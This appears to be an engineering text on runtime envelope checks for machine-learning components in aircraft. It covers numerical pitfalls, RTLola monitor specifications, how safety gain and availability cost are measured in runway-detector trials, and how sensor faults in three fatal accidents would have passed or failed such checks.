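The running time of the linear program is harder to limit. Five inputs give six equations. At each step, a common type of solver chooses which six of the 106 unknowns (100 weights and six auxiliary variables) may be non-zero, and there are about 1.7 billion possible choices. A solver that never repeats a choice must eventually stop, but this bound is too large to use for a time budget. Typical problems of this size may take only tens of steps. Developers can cap the number of steps and reject the input when the solver reaches the cap, but they then have to show that this rarely happens with valid inputs.

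Separating the solver from the check on its weights also helps. The solver computes the weights, and a short program checks that none is negative, that they sum to one and that the weighted average of the vertices equals the input. The requirement must state a tolerance because rounding prevents exact equality. With 100 vertices, the average takes 500 multiplications. With this separation, a faulty solver can cause a false rejection but not a false acceptance. The developers must still prevent the solver from exceeding its time slot or overwriting other memory.

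### Rounding errors

Rounding can affect even a single comparison. Suppose a requirement sets an inclusive upper limit of Mach 0.7. Stored as a four-byte number, 0.7 becomes about 0.69999999. If the input arrives as an eight-byte number, a reading of 0.7 is slightly larger than the stored limit, and the check rejects it. The same problem affects the vertices of a hull, which are training points that lie exactly on its faces. Rounding can make the check reject some of them, so each inequality needs a small allowance.

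The formula used in a distance check can affect its accuracy. Some fast programs calculate (x − y)² as x² + y² − 2xy. For altitudes of 3,000 and 3,000.5 feet, the correct answer is 0.25, but with four-byte floating-point numbers, y² is rounded from 9,003,000.25 to 9,003,000 and the result is zero. Subtracting before squaring gives the right answer.

The kernel score has a similar problem near 1. If two bumps each have a height of 0.9999, the score is 0.99999999, which rounds to 1 when stored as a four-byte number. Christensen and colleagues found that direct calculation gave exactly 1 for 26.3% of their VCAS test points. A score rounded to 1 still passes a threshold of 0.99, but developers cannot set or test a threshold among scores that have all rounded to 1. The team therefore adds the logarithms of 1 − αᵢ and compares the sum with ln(1 − threshold). The order of addition can still change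 the last digits of the sum, so the airborne program should process the examples in a fixed order.

### Verifying the limits and stored examples

DO-178C calls a separate file of this kind a parameter data item. Developers can verify the file separately from the program if they have shown that the program works with every file in the specified format and responds safely to files that violate the format. They can then change the limits by supplying a new file, without changing the program.

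The format should require every limit to have a unit and every lower limit to be below its upper limit. The second rule would have caught the reversed path angles in the original LARD definition. The file should also identify the network it belongs to, so that the software can reject limits meant for a different network.

An engineer can review the ten limits of a box in an afternoon. Reading 622,110 examples at one per second would take 173 hours, and the engineer would probably miss a wrong value that looked plausible. It is better to build the file from the same recordings with two independently written programs and compare the results. Developers who rely on one program without checking its output have to qualify that program as a tool, which means producing evidence that it works correctly.

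The data can also change in flight, because radiation at altitude occasionally flips a bit in memory. One flipped bit can turn a box's stored limit of 25 into about 4.6 × 10²⁰, which no angle of attack will exceed. The same error in one of thousands of stored examples usually affects only a small region. However, a box takes up only 40 bytes, so the software can easily store two copies and compare them before every use. A 12.4 MB file needs error-correcting memory or a checksum that the software recalculates at intervals.

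### Whether the boundary is in the right place

Conventional verification can show that the software implements the boundary in its requirements, but not that the boundary is right. Suppose the requirement for the invented network sets an upper limit of 20 degrees, and the software accepts 20.0 and rejects 20.1. All the tests pass and coverage is complete. But if every training flight was flown with flaps retracted, the network may be wrong at 15 degrees with the flaps extended, and no test derived from that requirement will reveal the error. Computing a box from the training data and then confirming that the same data lie inside it doesn't help, because that only tests the arithmetic.

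Evidence for the boundary has to come from the network, its data and the aircraft. The developers must justify each limit and margin. They should test the network on flights not used for training, especially near the limits and in parts of the envelope with few examples. Specialists should look for missing parameters, such as flap setting. The developers also have to show that the fallback function can take over from any state in which the check might reject an input.

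Issue 2 of EASA's guidance contains objectives for this evidence. One is for applicants to validate their requirements, including those that define the ODD. Another is for them to confirm the "appropriateness of the defined ODD" and of the data sets. Christensen and colleagues compared their kernel method with these objectives and concluded that it can direct expert review but not replace it. They also concluded that it can support the second objective only if independent information shows which conditions belong in the ODD.

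Retraining can invalidate this evidence while the check continues to pass all its own tests:

| Change | Program | Limits or stored examples | Evidence about the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights from the same data | Unchanged | Unchanged for physical inputs; rebuild if they depend on the network's internal values or errors | Repeat the tests and proofs inside the envelope |
| New or corrected training data | Unchanged if the file format stays the same | Recompute, recalibrate and verify again | Repeat after retraining |
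| New or differently scaled input | Revise where necessary and verify again | Rebuild | Repeat |
| Wider ODD with the same network | Unchanged | Revise the limits and verify again | Test the added conditions |

### A formal specification in RTLola

Requirements in ordinary language often leave details open, such as what the check should do before the first value arrives. Writing them in a formal language requires developers to settle those details. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) explains RTLola, the formal language DLR used in the drone flight test. An RTLola specification describes streams, which are sequences of values over time. Input streams come from the aircraft, output streams are computed from other streams, and a trigger reports a violation.

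A rule for the invented network might look like this, with the flight-path angle as "path" and the airspeed limits left out for brevity:

```
input aoa: Float
input pitch: Float
input path: Float

output residual := pitch - path - aoa
output inside := aoa >= -4.0 && aoa <= 20.0
              && residual >= -1.5 && residual <= 1.5

output use_network @10Hz :=
    inside.aggregate(over: 200ms, using: count) > 0 &&
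    inside.aggregate(over_exactly: 1s, using: forall).defaults(to: false)

trigger @10Hz !use_network "Use the fallback function"
```

RTLola calculates "inside" whenever the three angles arrive together. Ten times a second, it calculates "use_network", which is true only if at least one complete set arrived in the last 200 milliseconds and every set in the last second was inside. During the first second there is not enough history, so "use_network" defaults to false, which selects the fallback function.

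Before the monitor runs, the RTLola tools analyse which streams depend on one another. They reject a specification in which two streams each need the other's current value, because neither could be calculated first. They also calculate how many past values the monitor must keep, so its memory use has a known limit. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* reports that three monitors for a DLR unmanned helicopter each needed at most 600 bytes and about 2.1 watts on a programmable chip. RTLola can also create new streams during flight, for example one for each approaching aircraft, but memory use then has no fixed limit. An envelope check with a fixed set of inputs does not need this feature.

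*Leveraging Static Analysis* (2023) presents the RTLola Playground, a web tool where developers can try a specification on recorded data. It plots intermediate values as well as violations, which helps reviewers understand a rule. For use on the aircraft, RTLola can generate Rust code or a circuit description for a chip. Developers must either verify the generated code as they would handwritten code or qualify the generator. A chip falls under a separate hardware standard, DO-254.

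### Generating the monitor from an ODD model

*From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (Torens, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how to generate the monitor from the ODD automatically. An engineer enters the operating conditions in a graphical tool and selects the narrower ranges that form the ODD. The tool exports them as a text file, and a Python program turns each limit into an RTLola trigger. For the drone's height, the file contained limits of 20 and 50 metres and warning limits of 25 and 45 metres.

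The engineer still has to match each ODD parameter to a recorded signal by hand. The autopilot log contained altitude above sea level in millimetres, rather than height above the ground in metres. The published rule has limits of 200 and 230, which evidently include an offset of 180 metres for the ground elevation. They do not include the factor of 1,000, so someone has to convert the logged altitude to metres before using the rule, or the upper trigger would report a violation all the time.

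Pitch and roll need similar care. One of the two log files the team lists contains the attitude setpoint, which in the PX4 autopilot is the commanded attitude. A gust can tilt the drone further than commanded, so a rule based on the setpoint could accept an image taken at too steep an angle.

The team tested the generated rules on logs from the drone flights and from a simulated Boeing 737-200. A script changed the 737's autopilot targets to push the aircraft outside its limits. These tests covered the rules but not their operation on board. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes continuing work that also generates test scenarios at the edges of the ODD, where mistakes in limits and comparisons are easiest to detect.

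### Missing values, units and angles

The check must reject missing values. Computers often represent a missing or invalid number as NaN ("not a number"), which in ordinary floating-point arithmetic is neither less than nor greater than any limit. A check that rejects values below 200 or above 230 will therefore accept NaN, and the generated triggers have this form. Writing the check to accept only values of at least 200 and at most 230 avoids this error.

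Default values can also hide missing data. The examples in the tutorial by Baumeister and colleagues use the last known position, or zero if none has arrived. If the invented network's check did the same for its three angles, it would start with an angle of attack of zero and a residual of zero, which are both well inside the envelope. Reusing the last value also hides a failed sensor unless the check measures the value's age.

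Signals that arrive at different times can cause another failure. RTLola calculates the residual only when all three angles arrive at the same instant. If they never do, a trigger on the residual alone will never fire. The count in the example rule prevents this by causing a rejection when no complete set arrives within 200 milliseconds. The check must also use the same sample as the network. If the angle of attack changes by 10 degrees per second and the two programs use samples 40 milliseconds apart, their values differ by 0.4 degrees.

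The monitor can also fail silently. On the DLR helicopter, a periodic trigger could report its result only when the next data arrived, so if all the data stopped, it could not report until they resumed. The switch should therefore use the network only while it keeps receiving fresh acceptances, and treat a missing acceptance as a rejection.

Unit errors often enter through the code that connects the monitor to the aircraft. At Volocopter, Baumeister and colleagues tested monitors on log files, then with simulated systems, then on the actual hardware and finally in flight, though not every monitor reached flight. After the log tests, they kept the specification fixed and changed only the connecting code. This preserves the evidence about the specification's rules, but the connecting code that runs in flight needs its own tests for units, signs and reference points. Their software confirms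 at start-up that every monitor input has a matching signal, but a signal can match in name and type and still use a different unit.

Angles that wrap around at 360 degrees need a different form of limit. If a data set contains headings from 355 degrees through north to 5 degrees, its minimum is 0 and its maximum is just under 360, so limits built from them accept every heading. Before setting limits, the developers should subtract the runway heading and convert the difference to the range from −180 to 180 degrees. For example, an aircraft heading 358 degrees towards a runway at 2 degrees has a raw difference of 356 degrees, which becomes −4.

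### Switching near the boundary

Suppose the true angle of attack is exactly at the 20-degree limit and independent noise shifts each reading slightly. About half the readings will be outside the limit. At 25 readings a second, a check that judged each one separately would switch between the network and the fallback function about 12 times a second. This rapid switching, called chattering, could jerk the controls whenever the two functions give different outputs.

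The example rule prevents it by rejecting at the first bad reading and accepting again only after a full second of good ones. This lowers availability. If 0.1% of ordinary readings fall outside the envelope at random, each one disables the network for a second, making it unavailable about 2.5% of the time.

The developers can instead require several bad readings before a rejection, as conventional sensor checks do. A sensor monitor can hold the last good value during this persistence time, but with an envelope check the system would have to keep using the network outside its envelope. If the angle of attack rises at 10 degrees per second, it can be 1.2 degrees beyond the limit when the third reading in a row fails. With the A330's one-second persistence time, it would be 10 degrees beyond. The developers should lower the check's limit by this overshoot, so with three readings a limit of 20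 degrees becomes 18.8 degrees.

A timer does not prevent slower switching. If the angle of attack swings between 18.5 and 20.5 degrees every five seconds, the check switches the network back on and then off again in each cycle. A separate re-entry limit solves this. For example, the check could reject above 20 degrees and accept again only below 18. In DLR's height model, the warning limits could serve as the re-entry limits, so the check would reject outside 20 to 50 metres and accept again only between 25 and 45.

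If the check uses a timer or a re-entry limit, its result depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Developers therefore have to test sequences of inputs and specify the check's initial state. At Volocopter, most time-dependent behaviour became visible only when the monitor ran with a simulated system.

### Sharing a sensor with the network

If the check and the network read the same vane, a fault in that vane affects both. A vane stuck at 5 degrees gives the box an ordinary value. The residual can reveal the error when the aircraft manoeuvres, but only if pitch and flight-path angle come from sensors that do not share the fault. A fault in shared software, such as a common unit conversion, also affects both the check and the network.

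Reading a second sensor helps if it fails in a different way from the first. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* gives the example of comparing position from a satellite receiver with position calculated by integrating accelerometer readings twice. The rule raises an alarm if the two positions differ by more than 0.5 metres. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error that large in ten seconds, so the published rule would soon raise alarms with ordinary sensors. A practical version has to correct the calculated position regularly, but if it uses the same satellite receiver for the correction, a slow error in the receiver can pass into both positions.

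## Measuring what an envelope check catches and what it costs

A check can meet all its software requirements and still reject the wrong inputs. Developers therefore run the check and the learned component together on inputs whose correct answers are known. They count how many of the component's errors the check stops and how many correct answers it discards.

### Four kinds of test data

The first kind is ordinary held-out data, from whole flights or runways that developers did not use to train the component or set the limits. These data show how often the check raises false alarms in normal conditions and how many everyday errors it misses. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) describes a benchmark that uses one data set to train the model, another to tune the monitor and a third to evaluate the monitor. Without the third set, developers could adjust a limit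 until the results looked good and then report those results.

A second test leaves a region out of training. For the invented network, the developers could set aside every flight with an angle of attack above 18 degrees, retrain the network and rebuild the check from the other flights, and test both on the flights they set aside. Image researchers often leave out a class of object instead. A classifier trained without a "frog" class misclassifies every frog, so each frog the check accepts is a missed detection. But the retrained network may still be right at 19 degrees, so the developers have to compare its outputs with the recorded values to find which accepted inputs are missed detections.

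A trial should test degraded inputs, such as foggy images or biased sensor readings, at several severities. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in three steps, their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step is clearly the one where the photographs become out-of-distribution, so the trial should report the component's accuracy at each step.

The fourth set consists of inputs on which the component is known to be wrong. A good network makes too few errors on ordinary data to test a check properly. If it is wrong on 0.1% of 10,000 inputs, it makes only ten errors, and a check that stops five of them might stop anywhere from 19% to 81% of such errors in the long run. Developers can collect more errors from simulations and earlier versions of the tests, but they can't use this set to measure false alarms.

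Many published trials only test whether a check can tell ordinary images from unfamiliar ones. Guérin and colleagues argue that trials should instead test whether it catches the component's errors, since a check can separate the two groups perfectly and still accept every error on ordinary images. This choice can change which of two checks scores better. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares GradNorm, a detection method, with a simple test of the network's highest class probability. The simple test was 27.54% worse than GradNorm when all ordinary images counted as acceptable, but 16.55% better when only correctly classified ones counted.

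### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for such trials. They give each prediction a safety score and a mission score, which add up what happens during the rest of the trip. They then take these averages:

safety gain = average of (safety with the check − safety without it)

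residual hazard = average of (safety with a perfect component − safety with the check)

availability cost = average of (mission score without the check − mission score with it)

The averages should weight each input by how often it occurs in operation. In the simplest version, every accepted error costs one unit of safety and every rejected correct answer costs one unit of the mission. The three measures then become counts divided by the number of inputs. Here is an invented example with 1,000 inputs:

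| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Component right | 855 | 45 |
| Component wrong | 40 | 60 |

The safety gain is 60/1,000, or 6%. The residual hazard is 4%, and the availability cost is 4.5%. The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the component's error rate, 10%. The safety gain and availability cost add up to the share of inputs the check rejects, 10.5%.

Even rejecting inputs at random stops some errors, so a positive safety gain does not prove that a check can recognise them. It helps to also compare the share of inputs rejected among those the component gets wrong and those it gets right. A random check would reject the same share of both, but this check rejects 60% of the inputs the component gets wrong (60 of 100) and 5% of those it gets right (45 of 900).

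### The runway-detection trial

Dario and colleagues used these measures to compare three checks on a runway detector. They trained a small network on 6,410 synthetic LARD images of 22 runways, all from inside the landing cone, and applied the checks in this order:

1. The cone check applies LARD's original limits to the aircraft's position and attitude.
2. The image-property check is an envelope check on brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It sets quantile limits, for example at 1%, in the same way as the German Aerospace Center's drone monitor, and an image fails if any of the four values is outside its limits.
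3. The internal box check runs after the detector. It tests values from the last layer before the output against boxes built from correct detections.

The ordinary test set had 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one of 79 other runways. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or reported one that was not there. A correct detection required 70% overlap, compared with 50% in the drone flights, so some errors were probably rectangles in roughly the right place.

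The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images, but its reported recall of 0.781 implies that it missed 21.9% of the runways, so it should have been wrong on at least that share of the images. The two figures may come from different confidence thresholds, and the difference is too small to affect the comparison between checks.

The first three columns of results below are percentages of all images. The last two follow from them.

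| Checks | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong images rejected | Right images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cone | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 23 | 20 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 20 | 19 |
| Internal box | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 20 | 8 |
| Cone and image properties | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 37 | 34 |
| Cone and internal box | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 37 | 25 |
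| Image properties and internal box | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 35 | 25 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 48 | 39 |

The image-property check reduced accepted errors from 20.2% to 16.1% of all images, but it did hardly better than rejecting images at random. It rejected 20% of the images that the detector got wrong and 19% of those it got right. With about 450 wrong images in the test, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The cone check did little better, since the detector was right on about 78% of the images outside the cone and 80% of those inside it.

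Only the internal box clearly distinguished errors from correct answers. It stopped about as many errors as the image-property check with less than half the loss of availability, probably because its values depend on how the detector processed the image.

Together, the three checks stopped about half of the detector's errors. They also rejected correct answers on 31.1% of all images, bringing the total rejected to 40.8%. Rejecting the same share at random would have let through errors on 12.0% of all images, compared with 10.5% for the three checks. Of the answers the checks accepted, 17.7% were still wrong.

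The checks reject different images, and their separate gains nearly add up. Dario and colleagues take this near-addition as evidence that the checks complement one another. But three unrelated checks with the same individual rejection rates would have stopped about 51% of the errors, slightly more than the 48% stopped in the trial. The near-addition therefore shows that the checks overlap little, but it does not show whether each check is good at finding errors.

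The image-property check also rejected far more ordinary images than its design suggests. If its limits cut off 1% at each end of each property, at most about 8% of images similar to the training images should fail. In the trial, 19.1% failed. The limits came from 22 runways, and new runways have different surroundings. Some test images also lay outside the cone, while all the training images lay inside it.

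The specification requires some of the loss of availability. Every correct answer that the cone check rejected came from outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is supposed to work. A developer should report those rejections separately from the ones inside the ODD, because only rejections inside the ODD can be reduced without changing the specification.

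### The degraded images

The team next degraded each of the 2,212 images in fifteen ways, using five effects at three severities. The cone check does not use the image, so the team left it out of this test. The table shows the results for the image-property check, again as percentages of all images in each condition.

| Effect and severity | Detector wrong | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | All images rejected |
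|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 28.1 | 23.8 | 4.3 | 57.2 | 81.0 |
| Brightness, medium | 45.1 | 44.6 | 0.5 | 53.7 | 98.3 |
| Brightness, large | 60.5 | 60.5 | 0 | 39.5 | 100 |
| Defocus blur, small | 24.6 | 7.3 | 17.3 | 26.7 | 34.0 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1 | 42.1 | 0 | 57.9 | 100 |
| Defocus blur, large | 61.6 | 61.6 | 0 | 38.4 | 100 |
| Fog, small | 24.2 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 40.0 |
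| Fog, medium | 26.1 | 19.9 | 6.2 | 58.7 | 78.6 |
| Fog, large | 29.3 | 28.1 | 1.2 | 66.6 | 94.7 |
| Frosted blur, small | 27.2 | 5.2 | 22.0 | 14.4 | 19.6 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 19.4 |
| Frosted blur, large | 40.7 | 28.4 | 12.4 | 43.3 | 71.7 |
| Gaussian noise, small | 31.9 | 31.9 | 0 | 67.9 | 99.8 |
| Gaussian noise, medium | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0 | 40.0 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise, large | 81.6 | 81.6 | 0 | 18.4 | 100 |

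With medium defocus blur, the check rejected every image, including the 57.9% that the detector handled correctly. The residual hazard was therefore zero, as it would have been with the detector switched off.

Medium frosted blur had the opposite effect. The detector's error rate nearly doubled from its ordinary level to 38.6%, but the check rejected 19.4% of the images, almost the same share as without blur. The check stopped errors on 6.0% of the images and let through errors on 32.7%. This blur imitates a view through frosted glass, often by swapping nearby pixels. Swapping pixels would leave the average brightness and saturation unchanged and could create small edges to replace the ones it blurs.

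The check can also reject too many images, as it did with fog. Medium fog raised the detector's error rate only from 20.2% to 26.1%, but the check rejected 78.6% of the images. It rejected four times as many foggy images as frosted ones, although frost caused many more errors. The four properties measure how different an image looks from the training images, which may have little to do with how difficult it is for the detector.

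Within each condition, the check was no better at picking out the errors. With medium frosted blur, it rejected 16% of the images that the detector got wrong and 22% of those it got right. These two shares differed by no more than about six percentage points in any of the fifteen conditions. The check can detect some kinds of bad image, but it cannot identify which of them the detector will get wrong.

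Such a check is still useful if a condition causes errors on most images. The check stopped more than four errors for every correct answer it discarded under large Gaussian noise, but under medium fog it discarded about three correct answers for every error it stopped. Developers can make this comparison for each condition and decide whether the fallback function is good enough to justify the rejections. Fog is outside this detector's ODD anyway, because the specification requires clear daylight.

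The internal box did best on ordinary images but badly on noisy ones. With large noise, it rejected 6% of the images that the detector got wrong and 46% of those it got right. This is probably because the check tests the values behind each detection, so it has nothing to test when noise hides the runway completely and the detector reports nothing. A landing system could treat a missing detection as a failure, which would catch many of these errors without an envelope check.

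Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for degraded images because such images are rare. Their rarity may justify that rate, but it does little for availability, because the image-property check also discards correct answers on ordinary images. If 5% of images had medium fog and the rest were ordinary, the check would discard correct answers on 17.2% of all images, and ordinary images would account for 14.3 of those percentage points. The team concludes that its checks' availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

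### From single images to a whole landing

A landing system processes a sequence of images, so the effect of a rejection depends on how the system responds and whether the check also rejects later images. The published rejection rate of 19.1% is therefore not enough to determine how often the detector would be available. Suppose the system takes ten images a second and, after any rejection, uses the detector again only after a full second of accepted images. If the check rejected 19.1% of images independently, the detector would be available about 12% of the time. If it instead rejected every image in 19.1% of landings and none in the others, the detector would be available in 81% of landings.

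Guerin and colleagues measured this difference in a driving simulation. A car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out between parked cars, and a monitor stopped the car if the image had low contrast or detections appeared implausibly. The team ran the scenario 53 times with various image faults. When they scored each image separately, the monitor had a safety gain of 18.7%, a residual hazard of 6.0% and an availability cost of 6.5%. When they scored accidents and driving time instead, the monitor prevented only half of the accidents and had an availability cost of 80%. The car did not restart after the monitor stopped it, so a false alarm 44 images into a 220-image run would lose the remaining 176 images of driving time.

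A false alarm can also reduce safety. In another of their tests, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone, and a monitor rejected zones it classified as unsafe. If it rejected every zone, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored zone by zone, but only about a third when scored by where the drone landed, because it sometimes rejected the only good zone. A false alarm on a runway detector could similarly reduce safety if the fallback function is a go-around and little fuel is left.

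Whole-system trials are therefore worth the extra effort. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes trials that replay the same scenarios with and without a monitor, and cites Cofer and colleagues' simulation of aircraft taxiing. The three measures also work outside aviation. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them to test a monitor for a car's perception system.

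### Other measurements

The German Aerospace Center's drone flights are the closest comparison from aviation, but they do not provide the three measures. Torens and colleagues report a recall of 0.51 overall and 0.87 inside the flight limits, so images inside the limits contained at most about 59% of the labelled objects (0.51/0.87). The limits therefore excluded at least 40% of the objects. However, the team broke the limits on purpose in half the flights, so we cannot use this share to predict how often the check would reject images in service.

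Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, report a larger test, but from a car factory. A network inspected photographs of welds, and a monitor checked their brightness and blur. The team set the brightness limits by altering images and finding where the network's performance fell sharply, so the limits are tied more closely to the network than a quantile of the training data would be. An independent laboratory then tested the monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor caught 90% to 100% of the images with medium or strong degradation, depending on the type of degradation, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were for images with little or none.

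These figures cannot be compared with those from the runway trial because the laboratory scored the monitor against the amount of degradation and did not check whether the network had classified the weld correctly. Under that scoring, rejecting every image with medium defocus blur, as the runway check did, would have counted as a perfect result.

Kaakai and Raffi also argue that a single wrong prediction should not cause an accident in a well-designed system, so persistent errors are the greater concern. Neither the runway trial nor the weld test measured how long errors last. If a detector were wrong on 20% of images and its errors were independent, five errors in a row would occur in about one of every 3,000 sequences of five images. Successive images of the same runway are much alike, so such runs are probably far more common.

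### What the trials leave unmeasured

None of these trials measured the rejection rate over months of ordinary flying. Dario and colleagues used only synthetic images, because their detector had trained on nothing else. LARD also contains real footage, which Bougacha and colleagues describe as divided into nominal and edge cases. Testing on that footage would be a natural next step, but selected footage cannot show how often each condition occurs in service. Daedalean's *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021) includes flight-test results and a section on out-of-distribution detection, but a development campaign is usually too short and too carefully planned to establish a rate for a whole fleet.

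To show with 95% confidence that a check wrongly interrupts fewer than one landing in 1,000, developers would need about 3,000 independent, representative landings with no wrongful interruptions. They could collect these by running the detector and the check on aircraft in service without connecting either to the controls. They could then compare the detector's outputs with the surveyed position of each runway, count the errors and rejections, and measure how long each lasted.

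## Sensor faults and model errors that stay inside the envelope

An envelope check cannot detect a sensor fault or model error that leaves every checked quantity inside the training envelope. With such an in-envelope fault, the check accepts the input and the system uses a wrong output. A sensor fault gives the network false information about the flight, though the network itself may be working as its developers intended, while a model error makes the network produce a wrong answer from correct information.

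Three fatal accidents illustrate the sensor faults. None of the aircraft had a machine-learning component, so any account of what an envelope check would have done is hypothetical.

### A radio altimeter that read -8 feet

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed on its approach to Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, killing nine people. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a reflected radio signal. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left altimeter read -8 feet during the approach while the right one read correctly.

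The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used the left altimeter unless that altimeter marked its own reading as failed. The left altimeter read -8 feet and marked the reading as normal. The autothrottle is supposed to cut thrust to idle just before touchdown, when the aircraft is below 27 feet with its flaps extended. Because of the false reading, it cut thrust while the aircraft was still far above the ground, and the aircraft slowed until it stalled.

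The altimeter's computer passed its self-test after the accident. Boeing estimated that 737s of this generation had 456 incidents in 2008 in which a radio altimeter gave a wrong height without a failure warning. In another 2,075, the display showed a warning or the altimeter did not work at all. The validity flag therefore missed about 18% of the incidents.

The training data for a learned landing component would run down to touchdown and so include heights close to zero. A box would have rejected the same reading of -8 feet only if no training record went that low, and it would have accepted a faulty reading of +5 feet. A hull built from radio height and altitude above sea level might also have missed the fault. If the data included landings at sea level and at an airport 5,000 feet up, a radio height near zero at an altitude of 2,000 feet would lie between the two, inside the hull.

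The check also needs the elevation of the ground, which allows developers to bound another residual:

altitude above sea level − ground elevation − radio height

A radio altimeter's reading can be checked against the barometric altitude minus the terrain height from a map. The difference is close to zero when the readings are correct. It was about 2,000 feet for the faulty altimeter, on an aircraft flying at 2,000 feet over the low ground near Amsterdam. A limit of several hundred feet, set to allow for errors in the map and the pressure setting, would still have rejected that reading.

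Comparing the two altimeters' readings would also have worked. From 2006, new 737s with another manufacturer's autothrottle reduced thrust for touchdown only if the two heights agreed to within 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use that software. The Board's tests found, however, that the comparison could not always prevent an unwanted thrust reduction.

Faults like this can widen the envelope. Recordings from the accident aircraft contained 148 wrong radio heights in 1,143 flights, and pilots had reported only a few of them. If developers trained a network on such recordings and relied on the validity flag to remove wrong heights, the errors would stay in the training data. Even a nearest-neighbour check that required neighbours from five different flights might then accept similar errors.

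### A vane that read 21 degrees too high

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing everyone on board. The left and right angle-of-attack sensors differed by a constant 21 degrees or so, according to flight recorder data in the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT). The committee found that mechanics had replaced the left sensor the day before the crash and that their installation test did not reveal its bias, according to the Indonesian news site Medcom.id.

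The aircraft's computers monitored the sensor's electrical circuits, but a constant offset does not damage them, and the recorder shows no angle-of-attack failure. A biased vane also moves normally when the aircraft pitches up, so it would pass a test of whether it responds to a manoeuvre.

MCAS, which pushes the nose down at high angles of attack, used only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight. It repeatedly commanded nose-down trim until the crash. A tight upper limit on its input would have defeated its purpose, because it had to work near the stall. A learned replacement would need training data from the same region, so its envelope check would also have to accept high angles.

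A limit on the difference between the two vanes' readings would have caught the fault. The 737 MAX was supposed to display an alert when the readings differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds, but the delivered software enabled this alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20% of airlines had chosen the indicator, and Lion Air was not one of them. The residual would also have caught the fault if the pitch and flight-path angles were correct, since it would have been about -21 degrees in steady, wings-level flight.

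Two other comparisons did raise alerts, because the wrong angle of attack had affected the left airspeed and altitude. The first officer called out both disagreements, and the captain then asked for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. As KNKT describes the design, even a working angle-of-attack alert would have required no action from the crew. A consistency check therefore protects the aircraft only if something acts on the result.

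### Two vanes frozen at the same angle

XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed off the French coast on 27 November 2008. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, found that water had entered two of the three angle-of-attack sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft before painting it. The water froze in flight and held both vanes at nearly the same small angle, which is normal in cruise. The crew later slowed the aircraft at low altitude to test its protection against high angles of attack, but the protection did not activate and the aircraft stalled.

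Comparing sensors made matters worse here, because if two frozen vanes read 4 degrees and a healthy one reads 12, the median is 4 and the healthy vane looks faulty. A bounding-box check would also have accepted the frozen value, as would any other envelope check while the aircraft was cruising.

The residual could have revealed the fault without a third vane once the aircraft slowed. As the nose rose, pitch increased faster than the flight-path angle, while the measured angle of attack stayed the same.

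### Three faults in the invented network

The invented network can show how a box, a hull and a distance check respond to such faults. Suppose the aircraft is flying at constant altitude in still air, with its wings level and a true angle of attack of 3 degrees. The training data include pull-ups and push-overs at every speed, so airspeed alone does not determine the angle of attack. The distance check divides each input by its training range and uses the threshold of 0.20 from the earlier example.

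| Vane fault | Box from training data | Convex hull | Distance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 24° instead of 3° | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Stays at 3° while the aircraft slows from 120 to 60 m/s | Accepts | Rejects by 98 m/s at the latest | May accept throughout |
| Drifts by 1°, so it reads 4° | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The box accepts the reading of 24 degrees because its upper limit is 25. Adding the 20-degree limit from the operational design domain (ODD) would reject this reading, but the same 21-degree bias would turn a true angle of -2 degrees into 19, which would pass. The hull rejects the reading of 24 because its residual is 3 − 0 − 24 = -21 degrees, and every point in the hull has a residual between -1.5 and 1.5 degrees. The distance check also rejects it because the scaled distance to the nearest training record is at least 19.5/56.3, or 0.35.

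The frozen vane takes longer to detect. The true angle follows the 1/V² curve from the hull example, so it reaches 12 degrees at 60 metres per second. The residual reaches 1.5 degrees at 98 metres per second, when the true angle is 4.5 degrees. If the aircraft slows by 1 metre per second each second, the hull may take 22 seconds to reject the input. At 60 metres per second, the residual is 9 degrees, but the distance to the nearest training record could be as small as 7.5/56.3, or 0.13. The distance check may therefore miss this error unless its developers include the residual as a feature.

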